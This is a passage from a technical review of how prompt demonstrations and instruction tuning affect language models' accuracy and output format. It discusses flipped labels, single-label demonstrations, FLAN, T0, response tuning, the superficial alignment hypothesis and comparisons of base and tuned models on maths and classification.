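Unlike random labels, flipped labels consistently contradict what a model already associates with the label words, because every positive review is labelled Negative and every negative one Positive. If the model follows these demonstrations, its accuracy against the original labels should fall below 50% on a two-label task.

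Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) ran this test with 16 demonstrations per label in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*. Small models mostly kept to the usual meaning of the labels, while larger ones followed the flipped labels more often. Accuracy, scored against the usual labels, fell to 31% for the largest PaLM model, a base model with 540 billion parameters. It fell from 90.3% to 22.5% for OpenAI's text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model.

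They also replaced the labels with "Foo" and "Bar", so a model could learn the rule only from the demonstrations. This lowered accuracy much more for small models than for large ones. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the two smaller models in OpenAI's Codex family scored close to chance, while the largest scored over 80%.

Wei and colleagues compared the PaLM models with Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned versions. Flan-PaLM was better at learning the meaningless labels, by 9.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter model. But it was less likely to follow flipped labels, and no version's accuracy fell below guessing. The result for text-davinci-002 shows that later training does not always make a model less likely to follow flipped labels.

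Newer small models can partly follow flipped labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. These are the accuracies of Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews, in per cent, leaving out unreadable answers:

| Demonstrations | Base, right labels | Base, flipped labels | Tuned, right labels | Tuned, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
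| 1 | 82.7 | 78.5 | 92.1 | 86.6 |
| 2 | 89.9 | 83.4 | 92.3 | 76.4 |
| 4 | 91.4 | 66.4 | 92.5 | 68.6 |
| 8 | 91.9 | 37.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 |

With eight flipped demonstrations, the base model gave the flipped label in 62.6% of its readable answers. If it had fully adopted the flipped rule, its accuracy would have been about 8%. The tuned model followed the flipped labels less often than the base model, as in the PaLM comparison. It also followed them less often on three of the other four tasks with two labels.

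Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot override the usual meaning of labels, because one measure was zero in every test. But that measure counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which always differ, so it would be zero for any model.

Demonstrations can help even when their labels are wrong. When asked whether two questions have the same meaning, the Llama base model was right 40.3% of the time without demonstrations, 77.3% with eight correct ones and 60.1% with eight whose labels were flipped. One possible reason is that the model strongly favoured one label in the zero-shot prompt, and seeing both labels reduced this preference.

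### Demonstrations that all share one label

Min and colleagues drew their random labels from the full set, so the model usually saw several different labels. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested models that saw only one. Six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters had to decide whether a description fitted a dog or a cat. They were right on 51% to 86% of the dog descriptions when the labels were balanced, and on 0% to 12% when all eight demonstrations were labelled "cat". For Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 42% with seven "cat" labels and 0% with eight.

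A further test used nonsense words as labels. When all eight demonstrations had the same label, the four models tested gave it over 92% of the probability. When the labels came from a set of five nonsense words, the models gave those five a combined 42% to 67%. The word "dog" received less than 0.2% in both cases. A few demonstrations can therefore lead a base model to put most of its probability on labels that have nothing to do with the task.

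Liu argues that this contradicts the theory of Xie and colleagues that models infer a hidden property of the text, because varied nonsense should give the model no information about the task. But eight nonsense labels are strong evidence that the document's next label will also be nonsense, so the results are compatible with the document-type explanation described earlier.

The models may still have had the right answer internally. Liu converted the activations in each layer of Llama-3.2-1B into word predictions. With single-label demonstrations, the middle layers favoured the right answer almost every time, but the later layers replaced it with the demonstrated label.

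Existing methods for correcting label bias left a 40-point gap between single-label and balanced prompts. Instruction-tuned models also had gaps of 52 to 87 points when prompted without a chat template. With its template, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had a gap of 18 points, but the benefit varied between model families.

This could affect the rolls task if a researcher took all the demonstrations from an answer key. Every solution would be labelled Correct, and a base model might accept almost any solution. This is an inference, because Liu did not test judgements of solutions, but including both labels is an easy precaution.

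### Right answers without the requested steps

Demonstrations can improve a model's answers without producing the form a researcher needs. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, wanted to change one step of a model's written reasoning and see whether its answer changed. For this they needed outputs with at least three separate steps. They checked whether the base version of Gemma-2-9B could provide them, using 50 questions each from GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The results, in per cent, were:

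| Test | Accuracy, zero-shot | Accuracy, three examples | Enough steps, zero-shot | Enough steps, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 50 | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| MMLU | 16 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8 | 36 | 0 | 22 |

Three worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy by 26 to 54 points, although the paper's text gives the range as 20 to 54. But only 0% to 22% of outputs had enough steps. On GSM8K, the model solved 38 of 50 problems but never wrote its reasoning in the form the experiment needed.

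Some of the gain in accuracy probably came from more readable answers. The zero-shot MMLU score was below chance, which suggests that many outputs had no usable answer. This evidence is weak because the score comes from only 50 questions, and Jia and Mu did not separately measure how often the final answers were readable.

Jia and Mu also do not report how the three examples were laid out. The model failed to copy the layout if the examples had numbered steps, but it may have copied it if their reasoning was in ordinary prose. Either way, high accuracy did not mean that the outputs had the required form. Jia and Mu left the base model out of their main experiment because any difference from the tuned model could have come from the format.

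Tests on tuned models also show that examples can raise a score by changing the form of the output rather than improving the answer. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested instruction-tuned models on GSM8K with a common scoring program that takes the last number in an output as the answer. The prompt asked for the answer in a box, so the program missed some right answers. Worked examples seemed to help with this program, but when they changed it to read the box, the zero-shot prompt did best.

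They then used the original program to test which part of the examples had helped. Accuracy fell when they masked the questions, and fell further when they also masked the reasoning but kept the phrase "So the answer is". When they masked that phrase too, accuracy returned to the zero-shot level. The examples had mainly taught the models to present answers in a form the program could find.

Some weaker or older models, including Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B, improved with examples even under the corrected scoring, so the examples seem to have helped these models with the reasoning itself. Gemma's gains could have come from either effect.

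The format of a judgement has two separate parts, the label and the explanation. If a prompt asks for a check of each line followed by a label, but its examples contain only labels, a base model may well write only the label. Researchers therefore need to measure both the label and the explanation.

### How few-shot prompts fail on judgements

The demonstrations may not be enough to identify the task. In the few-shot rolls prompt, the solution labelled Correct begins with a multiplication and the one labelled Incorrect begins with a subtraction. A model could infer that solutions beginning with a multiplication are correct, and would then accept the wrong solution to the rolls problem.

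More demonstrations make such coincidences rarer. Suppose an irrelevant feature is present in half of all solutions, whatever their label. The probability that it matches the labels of all k demonstrations is

(1/2)ᵏ

This chance is 1 in 4 for two demonstrations and 1 in 256 for eight. We don't know how often base models follow such accidental rules when they judge solutions. The risk may be smaller when the labels are familiar words, because Min and colleagues found that models relied little on the demonstrated rule.

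Examples in the prompt have also caused problems on other tasks. A single demonstration lowered a GPT-3 model's accuracy on the encyclopedia entries from 36.0% to 25.9%, mainly because the model often repeated the demonstration's label. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) found that the label of a single demonstration significantly affected several models' results when they judged whether one sentence follows from another. *Yuan 1.0* (2021) reports that demonstrations helped a Chinese model on tasks with 2 and 15 categories, but lowered its accuracy almost to the level of guessing on a task with 118. The developers attributed the drop to having more categories than the demonstrations could cover.

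Demonstrations that contain worked solutions may lead the model to write another solution. Min and colleagues suggest that input-label pairs prompt a model to copy their overall format, which would apply to solutions as well as labels. The maths-tuned model in *MR-GSM8K* almost stopped giving correct judgements when its prompt included three demonstrations. It is still an inference that worked solutions cause the same problem in base models. A direct test would use the same problems in two prompts, one with labels alone and one with a worked check before each label, and count how often the model gives a label.

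A base model may also give a label and then start a new example. In the rolls prompt, a blank line and the word "Problem" follow the label of every demonstration, so the model is likely to produce them after its own label too. None of the studies of demonstrations described here measured how often this happens. Zhao and colleagues stopped written answers at the end of the line, Krishna Kumar allowed three tokens, and Min and colleagues only compared probabilities.

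Researchers have measured the effects of order and layout well, but mostly on tasks such as labelling film reviews. Müller and colleagues' prompts and Lim and Lim's option labels show that layout can also change whether a model gives a permitted answer. A researcher studying judgements of solutions could test each set of demonstrations in several orders and layouts, and report the range of compliance and accuracy as well as the average.

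## What instruction tuning changes in the model

Unlike demonstrations, instruction tuning changes a model's weights, and researchers disagree about what that change does. Suppose a base model solves the rolls problem, while the instruction-tuned version answers "Incorrect". Tuning may have taught the model to check a student's work, which would be a new ability. It may have taught the model only to answer questions like this with one of the listed labels and no other text. Or the base model may already have linked the prompt to the right label but given other text more probability, so tuning only had to make the label more likely.

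All three accounts could be partly true, but they predict different results. If tuning teaches only form, its advantage should disappear when the scoring method makes every model choose a label, and training on instructions stripped of their meaning should work about as well as training on the originals. If tuning makes responses the model can already produce more likely, a model should learn to follow instructions even from training data that contains no instructions.

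### FLAN, T0 and InstructGPT

Early studies tested whether tuning on some types of task helps with other types. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2022) rewrote 62 datasets as instructions with answers and sorted them into 12 types of task. They tuned a base model with 137 billion parameters and called the result FLAN, a name later also used for a larger collection of training data. For each type they tested, they tuned a separate copy of the model on data that included no tasks of that type.

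These are some of the scores, in per cent. The base model's few-shot prompts had one to ten demonstrations:

| Task | Guessing | Base, zero-shot | Base, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 50.0 | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 50.0 | 34.9 | 58.9 | 72.1 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 33.3 | 33.3 | 54.7 | 43.0 |
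| Hard science questions (ARC) | 25.0 | 42.0 | 49.4 | 61.7 |
| Trivia with written answers (TriviaQA) | – | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| Yes-or-no questions on a passage (BoolQ) | 50.0 | 81.0 | 80.0 | 80.2 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 25.0 | 57.0 | 58.8 | 56.4 |

On film reviews and trivia, the base model matched FLAN once the prompt included examples, so it already had the ability but did not use it when prompted without them. Tuning did not help with HellaSwag, where the task is already to continue a text. FLAN beat the base model on only three of seven such tasks.

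FLAN's lead over the few-shot base model on QQP and ARC looks more like a new ability, though some of it may come from having the permitted answers listed in its prompts. FLAN received plain instructions with those answers after the word "OPTIONS", while the base model received the prompts OpenAI had designed for GPT-3.

Average scores on three unseen types of task rose from 49.9 when the training data covered one type to 63.5 when it covered seven. The instructions also helped. A copy trained on the same inputs and outputs without instructions, then tested with them, averaged 37.3 over four types of task, compared with 55.2 for FLAN. A copy trained with only the dataset's name added to each input averaged 46.6. The copy without instructions had seen the same answers in the same form, so learning the form of answers does not explain the whole gain.

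Instruction tuning lowered scores on unseen tasks for models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The researchers suggested that learning the training tasks had used up the small models' capacity. Hewitt and colleagues' results, described below, show that a 7-billion-parameter model can benefit from tuning on other data.

T0, a model with 11 billion parameters, provides a cleaner test of whether tuning teaches only form. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2022), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, compared it with its base model on four unseen kinds of task, using the same prompts for both. They used label scoring, so both models always chose a permitted answer. The median accuracies across prompts, in per cent, included:

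| Kind of task | Dataset | Guessing | Base | T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | RTE | 50 | 51.8 | 81.2 |
| Choosing the end of a story | Story Cloze | 50 | 48.9 | 94.7 |
| Choosing how a passage continues | HellaSwag | 25 | 27.7 | 33.7 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | Winogrande | 50 | 50.7 | 60.5 |
| Comparing the meaning of a word in two sentences | WiC | 50 | 50.2 | 57.2 |

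Format compliance cannot explain these gains. On RTE, the base model may have favoured one label regardless of the sentences, and tuning could have helped by removing that bias. This is less likely for Story Cloze, because its answer options are sentences that change with each item.

The results still don't show that tuning taught T0 to recognise a sensible ending. FLAN's base model scored 79.5% on Story Cloze without tuning or demonstrations, but it was much larger than T0's and was tested with prompts written for base models, while T0's was tested with instructions. T0's base model had also spent most of its pretraining filling gaps in text, with a shorter period of ordinary next-token prediction at the end. Its score near 50% could reflect missing knowledge, or prompts that it could not use. Sanh and colleagues found that the choice of prompt made a large difference for GPT-3, which scored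 58.8% on the RTE task with one prompt and close to chance with nine others.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT to carry out users' requests, a broader aim than doing well on standard tasks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how people ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt and a second model learned to predict their rankings. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train InstructGPT to write responses that the second model scored highly. Human raters also recorded whether an output failed to follow the instruction.

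When OpenAI trained the model on human-written responses, the model began to overfit after one pass through the data, becoming worse at predicting responses it had not seen. People still preferred the outputs of models trained for longer, and OpenAI used 16 passes. A model can therefore get better at satisfying requests while getting worse at predicting the exact responses that people wrote.

### Training on a list of allowed outputs

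Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested whether tuned models learn more than the form of an answer. They tuned a 770-million-parameter model on most of a collection of over 800 English tasks, each with a written definition. For a second version, they cut each classification task's definition to its list of labels and removed the definitions of other tasks. In the rolls prompt, this would leave only the words "Correct" and "Incorrect" in place of the instruction.

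A model tuned with full definitions and one tuned with label lists did almost equally well on new tasks when each was given the kind of definition it had seen in training. The same held for LLaMA-7B, a larger base model. Its accuracy on classification tasks was 4.4% before tuning, 59.2% after tuning with full definitions and 56.6% after tuning with label lists.

Kung and Peng then compared the smaller model with random guessing among the permitted labels. Tuning on a single example per task raised format compliance from 27% to 97% and overall accuracy from 12.8% to 43%. Guessing scored 42.6%. Dividing each accuracy by compliance gives the conditional accuracies:

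before tuning: 0.128 / 0.27 ≈ 47%

after tuning: 0.43 / 0.97 ≈ 44%

The whole gain therefore came from the model writing permitted labels more often. With 200 examples per task, overall accuracy reached 52%, which is better than guessing, so the additional training also taught the model something about which label to choose.

The comparison of definitions has a weakness, because the prompts still contained completed examples (two for the smaller model and one for LLaMA-7B), and a model could work out the task from these when the definition was missing. The near-equal scores show that the definitions added little to the examples and the label list, but they don't show that the models ignored what the task was. Kung and Peng also tuned models with examples that had wrong answers, which made little difference with at most 50 training examples per task. But wrong examples in the test prompt lowered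 every model's score, so the models did use the examples when answering.

T0 shows how a format problem can hide what a model has learned. In Kung and Peng's tests, it wrote a permitted label only 64.6% of the time, less often than their own tuned model, and its accuracy of 34.0% was lower than guessing. When they restricted its output to the permitted labels, its accuracy rose to 51.3%, which was higher than guessing and higher than the 47.1% their model reached under the same restriction.

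### Training without instructions

Hewitt and colleagues tested whether a model needs to see instructions at all. They used LIMA, a set of 1,030 varied instructions with carefully chosen responses, but replaced every instruction with an empty string. They called this response tuning. Its loss is the average of

−log p(response | empty string)

If the rolls problem were in this data, the training example would contain the chat markers, an empty user turn, and the response "Incorrect". The model could learn that an assistant might write "Incorrect", but not which problems call for that response.

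Hewitt and colleagues gave the same instructions to a response-tuned Llama-2-7B, which was trained on responses without their instructions, and to a normally instruction-tuned version. They used another language model to pick the better response, correcting for length. Equal models would each win 50% of the time. The response-tuned model won 43.3%, while the base model won 2.4%. They also ruled out two simple explanations. Replacing the markers "user" and "assistant" with A and B changed the win rate only to 41.8%. About a tenth of the LIMA responses began by restating the instruction, which might have revealed the missing instructions, but rewriting those responses made almost no difference in a second model, OLMo-7B.

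Hewitt and colleagues proposed that base models already connect instructions with suitable responses, but give more probability to text that isn't a response at all. They tested this by checking how often

p(its own response | instruction) > p(another instruction's response | instruction)

The base version of Llama-2-7B passed on 80.4% of pairs and the tuned version on 77.4%, where chance is 50%, so tuning did not improve this ability. This result is the strongest evidence that a base model can already contain a suitable response even when it doesn't write it.

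The test is easier than a judgement, though, because a model could pass by matching topics. A recipe for tiramisu is more likely than a biography after a request for tiramisu. "Correct" and "Incorrect" both fit the topic of the rolls prompt, so a model needs other information to rank them.

The responses in LIMA are at least varied and helpful. Hewitt and colleagues next trained models on a single narrow task, this time with its inputs included. These are the win rates against normally tuned versions of the same models, in per cent:

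| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Grade-school maths problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

When asked how US states got their names, the model trained on poems explained it in ordinary prose. Only the model trained on chess kept to its task, answering most requests with a chess game. The paper's introduction gives 23.7% as the result for poetry, but its results table gives that figure for maths.

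A win rate of about 23% is far above the base model's but far below 50%, so narrow training produces much weaker instruction following than LIMA does. The model's responses also depend on how closely a request resembles the training data. The model trained on maths problems answered most requests normally, apart from adding four hash signs and a number at the end. When requests closely resembled its training problems, it wrote solutions in their style. The rolls prompt is mostly a grade-school maths problem, so this model would probably solve it. Training that improves responses to general requests could therefore make a judgement of a maths solution less likely.

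### Three hand-written rules and the rolls problem

Hewitt and colleagues also made Llama-2-7B follow instructions without training it. They wrote rules that give each possible next token w a score s(w), and combined the scores with the base model's probabilities:

new p(w) = p_base(w) × e^s(w) / Z

Z makes the new probabilities sum to one. A score of 1 multiplies a token's weight by about 2.7, and a score of −1.5 multiplies it by about 0.22. There were three rules:

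1. The end-of-text token gets a score of 15 × (tokens written so far) / 250, so stopping becomes more likely as the response grows.
2. Fifteen tokens get fixed scores. Angle brackets and words such as "I" and "should" get between −3 and −6, because the base model used them to copy the chat markers or to refuse. Line breaks, marks for lists and headings, and the exclamation mark get +1.
3. Every token already used gets −1.5, to discourage repetition.

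With all three rules, the model won 24.4% of comparisons with the tuned version. Its win rate fell to 10.4% without the first rule, 16.3% without the second and 14.3% without the third. The researchers had adjusted the rules by hand on separate test requests, so the result shows that a simple change can be enough but doesn't show that tuning makes this particular change.

The rules would probably not produce a label for the rolls problem. In the invented example used earlier for label scoring, the base model gave "6" a probability of 0.40 as the first token and "Incorrect" 0.03. The response is still empty at the first token, so the first and third rules have no effect, and neither token is on the second rule's list. "6" therefore stays about 13 times as likely as "Incorrect". (The published code also applies the repetition penalty to words in the user's prompt, but both tokens appear there,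 so the ratio is the same.) Line breaks and list marks become more likely, but they would lead to a formatted solution instead of a label.

The rules could help the model stop once it has solved the problem. After "There are 34 rolls left", the response is about 30 tokens long, so the end-of-text token has a score of 1.8. Suppose the base model gives 0.4 to a line break that opens a new exercise and 0.2 to stopping. Before dividing by Z, the new weights are

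line break: 0.4 × e^1 ≈ 1.09

stop: 0.2 × e^1.8 ≈ 1.21

The model now stops, but its tidier solution still contains no judgement. The repetition penalty might also cause an arithmetic error. Many tokenisers split numbers into single digits, and the 4 in "34" has already appeared in "14" and "84". If the base model gives a probability of 0.80 to "4" and 0.19 to the unused digit "7", the penalty lowers the weight of "4" to 0.18, and the model writes 37.

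The rules would not suit a few-shot prompt either. After a one-token label, they give end-of-text a score of only 0.06, which raises the chance of stopping by about 6%, while they give the full +1 to the line break that starts another exercise.

A different rule, adding 3 to the scores of "Correct" and "Incorrect", would produce a judgement here. It multiplies their weights by about 20, giving 0.60 for "Incorrect" and 0.40 for each of "Correct" and "6", so the model would write "Incorrect". The ratio between the labels is still three to two, so the rule changes whether the model gives a judgement but not which one it favours. However, the rule would also make "Incorrect" more likely to appear in a recipe. A tuned model has to learn when a request calls for a label, which it can't do by adjusting a word's score by the same amount for every request.

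### How many token choices change

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues measured how often a tuned model and its base model would choose the same token. They took a response written by the tuned model and, at each position, gave the base model the prompt and the response so far, then checked where the tuned model's next token ranked among the base model's predictions.

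The chat version of Llama-2-7B, which also had preference training, produced the base model's top-ranked token at 77.7% of positions and one of its top three at 92.2%. Many of the tokens that ranked lower were stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" or the number that opens a list. In one answer about dog breeds, the base model ranked every token in the breed's name and size first. The two models differed most at the start of a response and less as it went on.

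Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly teaches a model the style of an assistant, while its knowledge comes from pretraining. They tested this by giving base models a general instruction and three carefully written examples instead of tuning them. Strong base models, including Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B, matched or beat their tuned versions in these tests.

Even with high agreement at each position, the base model might write a quite different response on its own. In the test, it always continued from text that the tuned model had written. If it agreed with the tuned model 77.7% of the time, independently at each position, it would choose the same first ten tokens in only 0.777¹⁰ ≈ 8% of responses. The real figure could be lower, since agreement is weakest at the start. Hewitt and colleagues add that a small number of changes can still be complex. A weak chess program might agree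 with a strong one on 95% of moves, but knowing which moves to change, and how, could be very hard.

When the task is to give a judgement, the one token that tuning changes may be the whole answer. This would be the case if the most likely next token after the rolls prompt were "6" for the base model and "Incorrect" for the tuned model. In a 200-token response, a difference at one position would affect only 0.5% of the tokens. If the tuned model explains its reasoning before giving a label, the base model might well predict the same label, because the tuned model's working would be in its context.

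### Is tuning superficial?

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that models gain almost all their knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches them which format to use with people. Testing this requires a way to separate format from ability, and recent studies have tried several.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, counted a change as superficial if a model could make it in its output layer, the last step, which turns internal activations into a score for each token. They kept the rest of the base model fixed and trained only this layer to imitate the chat version's probabilities. The accuracies on GSM8K, in per cent, were:

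| Model | Base | Base with new output layer | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.7 | 14.0 | 23.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.6 | 22.6 | 32.4 |

On average, the new layer recovered 58% of the gain in maths and 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers. It recovered all the gain on two tests of harmful or toxic output. It also removed most of the difference between the models in the first ten or so tokens of a response, where a model would begin either a label or a solution.

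In one of their examples, which resembles the rolls problem, a customer buys 3 dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model just added the three prices per dozen. With the new output layer, it calculated the cost of each item correctly ($204, $160 and $330) but gave the total as $894 instead of $694. The chat version got the total right. Chen and colleagues concluded that tuning improves reasoning as well as style. However, the new layer also improved how the model solved the problem, so their distinction between superficial and deeper changes doesn't match the everyday one between form and content.

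Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, avoided drawing such a line. They measured how much information someone must add to a model to reach a given score:

C(task at score δ | model) = length of the shortest program that uses the model and scores at least δ

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. Nobody can compute the shortest possible length exactly, so the researchers built programs by several methods and used the length of the shortest one as an upper limit. They tested models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on maths, translation and general instructions. A 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance on some of these tasks.

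A comparison of training stages supports the view that tuning makes existing abilities easier to reach. Pretrained models could reach strong scores, but getting the best from them typically took programs megabytes to gigabytes in size. After later training, much smaller programs reached the same scores. An ability can therefore depend on pretraining and still take a lot of information to bring out, which helps explain why critics of the hypothesis found that performance on many tasks keeps improving with a lot of additional training.

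None of their three tasks requires a label from a fixed set. For the rolls task, the measure would give separate results for compliance and accuracy. The rule that adds 3 to two labels takes one line of code, but a program that makes the model judge solutions well might need to be much longer.

In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (January 2025) tuned 90 models, starting from Llama-2 and Mistral base models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Their test tasks included classification, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They compared each tuned model, given no demonstrations, with its base model, given demonstrations. They accepted answers close in meaning to the right one, which reduced the effect of exact wording.

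Across tasks, the tuned models' scores correlated significantly with those of their base models. The tuned models did best on tasks similar to their training data. On a group of unrelated tasks, they solved only those that the base models could also solve with demonstrations. Bigoulaeva and colleagues concluded that tuning extends what a base model can do without giving it fundamentally new abilities. If this holds for judgements, a base model that can't tell right solutions from wrong ones even with good demonstrations should not gain that ability from general instruction tuning.

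The correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem. Some tasks are easier than others for almost any model, so even two unrelated models could have correlated scores. Comparing each tuned model with an unrelated base model would show how much of the correlation comes from shared pretraining. The result for unrelated tasks is more direct evidence, but it comes from only a few tasks.

The study also covers only supervised tuning on 37 general tasks, and training aimed at judging can have a larger effect. Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model that already gave verdicts, so better compliance probably doesn't explain all of its gain in judging accuracy.

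## Accuracy of base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model

Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version measures the effect of the later training only if both models take the same test with the same prompt, decoding method, number of samples and parser. The earlier comparisons showed that changing the prompt, decoding or parser can alter the gap between the same two models. The number of samples also matters, because a model with 20 attempts at a problem has more chances to be right than a model with one.

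Even an identical prompt can suit one model better than the other, so a researcher can test each model both with a plain-text prompt and with a chat template, and report all four results.

### Maths problems with twenty attempts

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compared eight pairs of models with 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Each model produced 20 outputs per problem, and a problem counted as solved if any of the 20 was right. This measure is called pass@20. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the scores in per cent were:

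| Model | Base, zero-shot | Tuned, zero-shot | Base, eight examples | Tuned, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.50 | 84.84 | 83.25 | 85.82 |
| SmolLM-3B | 86.50 | 72.02 | 93.25 | 90.07 |
| Llama3-3B | 56.71 | 61.86 | 73.92 | 81.27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.65 | 67.93 | 92.95 | 96.06 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.72 | 67.02 | 96.21 | 97.42 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.82 | 58.15 | 95.37 | 91.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.59 | 69.90 | 97.12 | 95.83 |
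| Kimi-K2 | 98.86 | 67.63 | 97.88 | 95.83 |

Without worked examples, the base model scored higher than the tuned model in seven of the eight pairs, by as much as 32.67 points for Llama3-70B. With eight worked examples, the base model scored higher in four pairs and the tuned model in the other four, and only one gap exceeded 4 points. Munjal and colleagues concluded that base models can already reason without examples and that tuned models depend on particular prompting patterns.

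They also used MedCalc, a set of about 1,000 clinical calculations, and Math-500, a set of harder maths problems that they graded with two programs. The last two columns below give the tuned model's score minus the base model's, in percentage points:

| Model | MedCalc, base | MedCalc, tuned | Math-500 gap, standard grader | Math-500 gap, Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 42.69 | 30.37 | +3.0 | +5.2 |
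| SmolLM-3B | 61.89 | 39.26 | +14.2 | +11.6 |
| Llama3-3B | 62.08 | 28.94 | +38.2 | +30.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.05 | 56.83 | −12.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.11 | 60.17 | −10.8 | −0.8 |
| Llama3-70B | 51.67 | 44.89 | +7.2 | +3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 62.99 | 65.81 | +5.4 | +3.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 76.22 | 70.11 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

In the zero-shot MedCalc tests, base models scored higher than their instruction-tuned versions in six of the eight pairs. Eight worked examples had brought the two versions level on GSM8K, but one example did not do so on MedCalc. Llama3-70B's base version led by 6.78 points without an example and by 19.10 with one.

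### Problems with the twenty-attempt comparison

The two kinds of model had the same number of attempts, but the prompt, decoding and parser all differed. For base models, the researchers used a method called CoT decoding, which takes the most probable first tokens and continues from each one greedily. The 20 outputs therefore all begin differently. For tuned models, they drew 20 samples at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature T changes the probability of each token w as follows:

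new p(w) = p(w)^(1/T) / Z

Z again makes the probabilities sum to one. At T = 0.05 the exponent is 20, so if two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the ratio between them grows from 1.5 to 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. The model then nearly always picks the first token, and many of its 20 outputs will be almost the same. In effect, the tuned models had little more than one attempt, compared with 20 different attempts for the base models.

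Varied attempts can raise pass@20 a great deal. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@20 = 1 − (1 − p)²⁰

A model that is right on 10% of its attempts would reach a pass@20 of 88%. A high pass@20 shows that a right answer is among the model's likely outputs, but someone who needs a single answer would still have to pick it out from the others.

The measure is almost useless for a judgement with two labels. A model that guessed between Correct and Incorrect would miss the right label in all 20 attempts on about one item in a million. CoT decoding would make the rolls problem even easier to pass. With the first-token probabilities used earlier to illustrate label scoring, one of the 20 outputs would begin with "Incorrect" and another with "Correct", so the base model would pass whichever judgement was right.

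Parsing also differed. Tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer in JSON, a structured data format, and a program repaired malformed outputs. Base models could answer in free text, from which a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, extracted the first final answer. The tuned models' zero-shot scores suggest trouble with the answer format. Kimi-K2, with a trillion parameters, scored 67.63% on GSM8K, well below the 84.84% of the smallest tuned model and its own 94.2% on the harder Math-500. Weak arithmetic is unlikely to explain the low score, but Munjal and colleagues did not report how many outputs had a readable answer, so their results can't show whether formatting was the cause.

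The choice of grader could nearly remove a gap or reverse it. Qwen3-14B's base version led by 10.8 points on Math-500 under the standard grader but by only 0.8 under Math-Verify, and for Kimi-K2 a different version led under each grader. The researchers checked answers by hand and found that the standard grader accepted a fraction that Math-Verify rejected because of how the model had typeset it. Both graders rejected the answer "C" where the answer key had the same letter in brackets.

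Some of the MedCalc figures may be wrong. The base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B come from different developers and were 30 points apart on zero-shot GSM8K, yet their MedCalc scores match to two decimal places in six of seven categories. In the one-example results, the row for the base version of Qwen3-0.6B is identical to the zero-shot row for the base version of Qwen3-8B. Copying errors seem more likely than coincidence. Without the two 3B pairs, base models still led in four of six zero-shot comparisons.

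Another test, Math-Perturb Hard, changes problems so that familiar solution methods no longer work. Tuned models scored much lower on it than on Math-500, but the paper gives no scores for base models, and their accuracy might have dropped just as much. Munjal and colleagues left to future work the obvious control of using the same sampling method for both kinds of model.

### Choosing a label under the same conditions

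Classification provides a better-controlled comparison. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) asked models to identify what a user wanted, such as to set an alarm or play music. They listed the permitted labels in the prompt, asked for the label only, and ended the prompt with "Label:" or "Intent:". Every model used greedy decoding with a 20-token limit, generation stopped at a line break, and the same program parsed all the answers.

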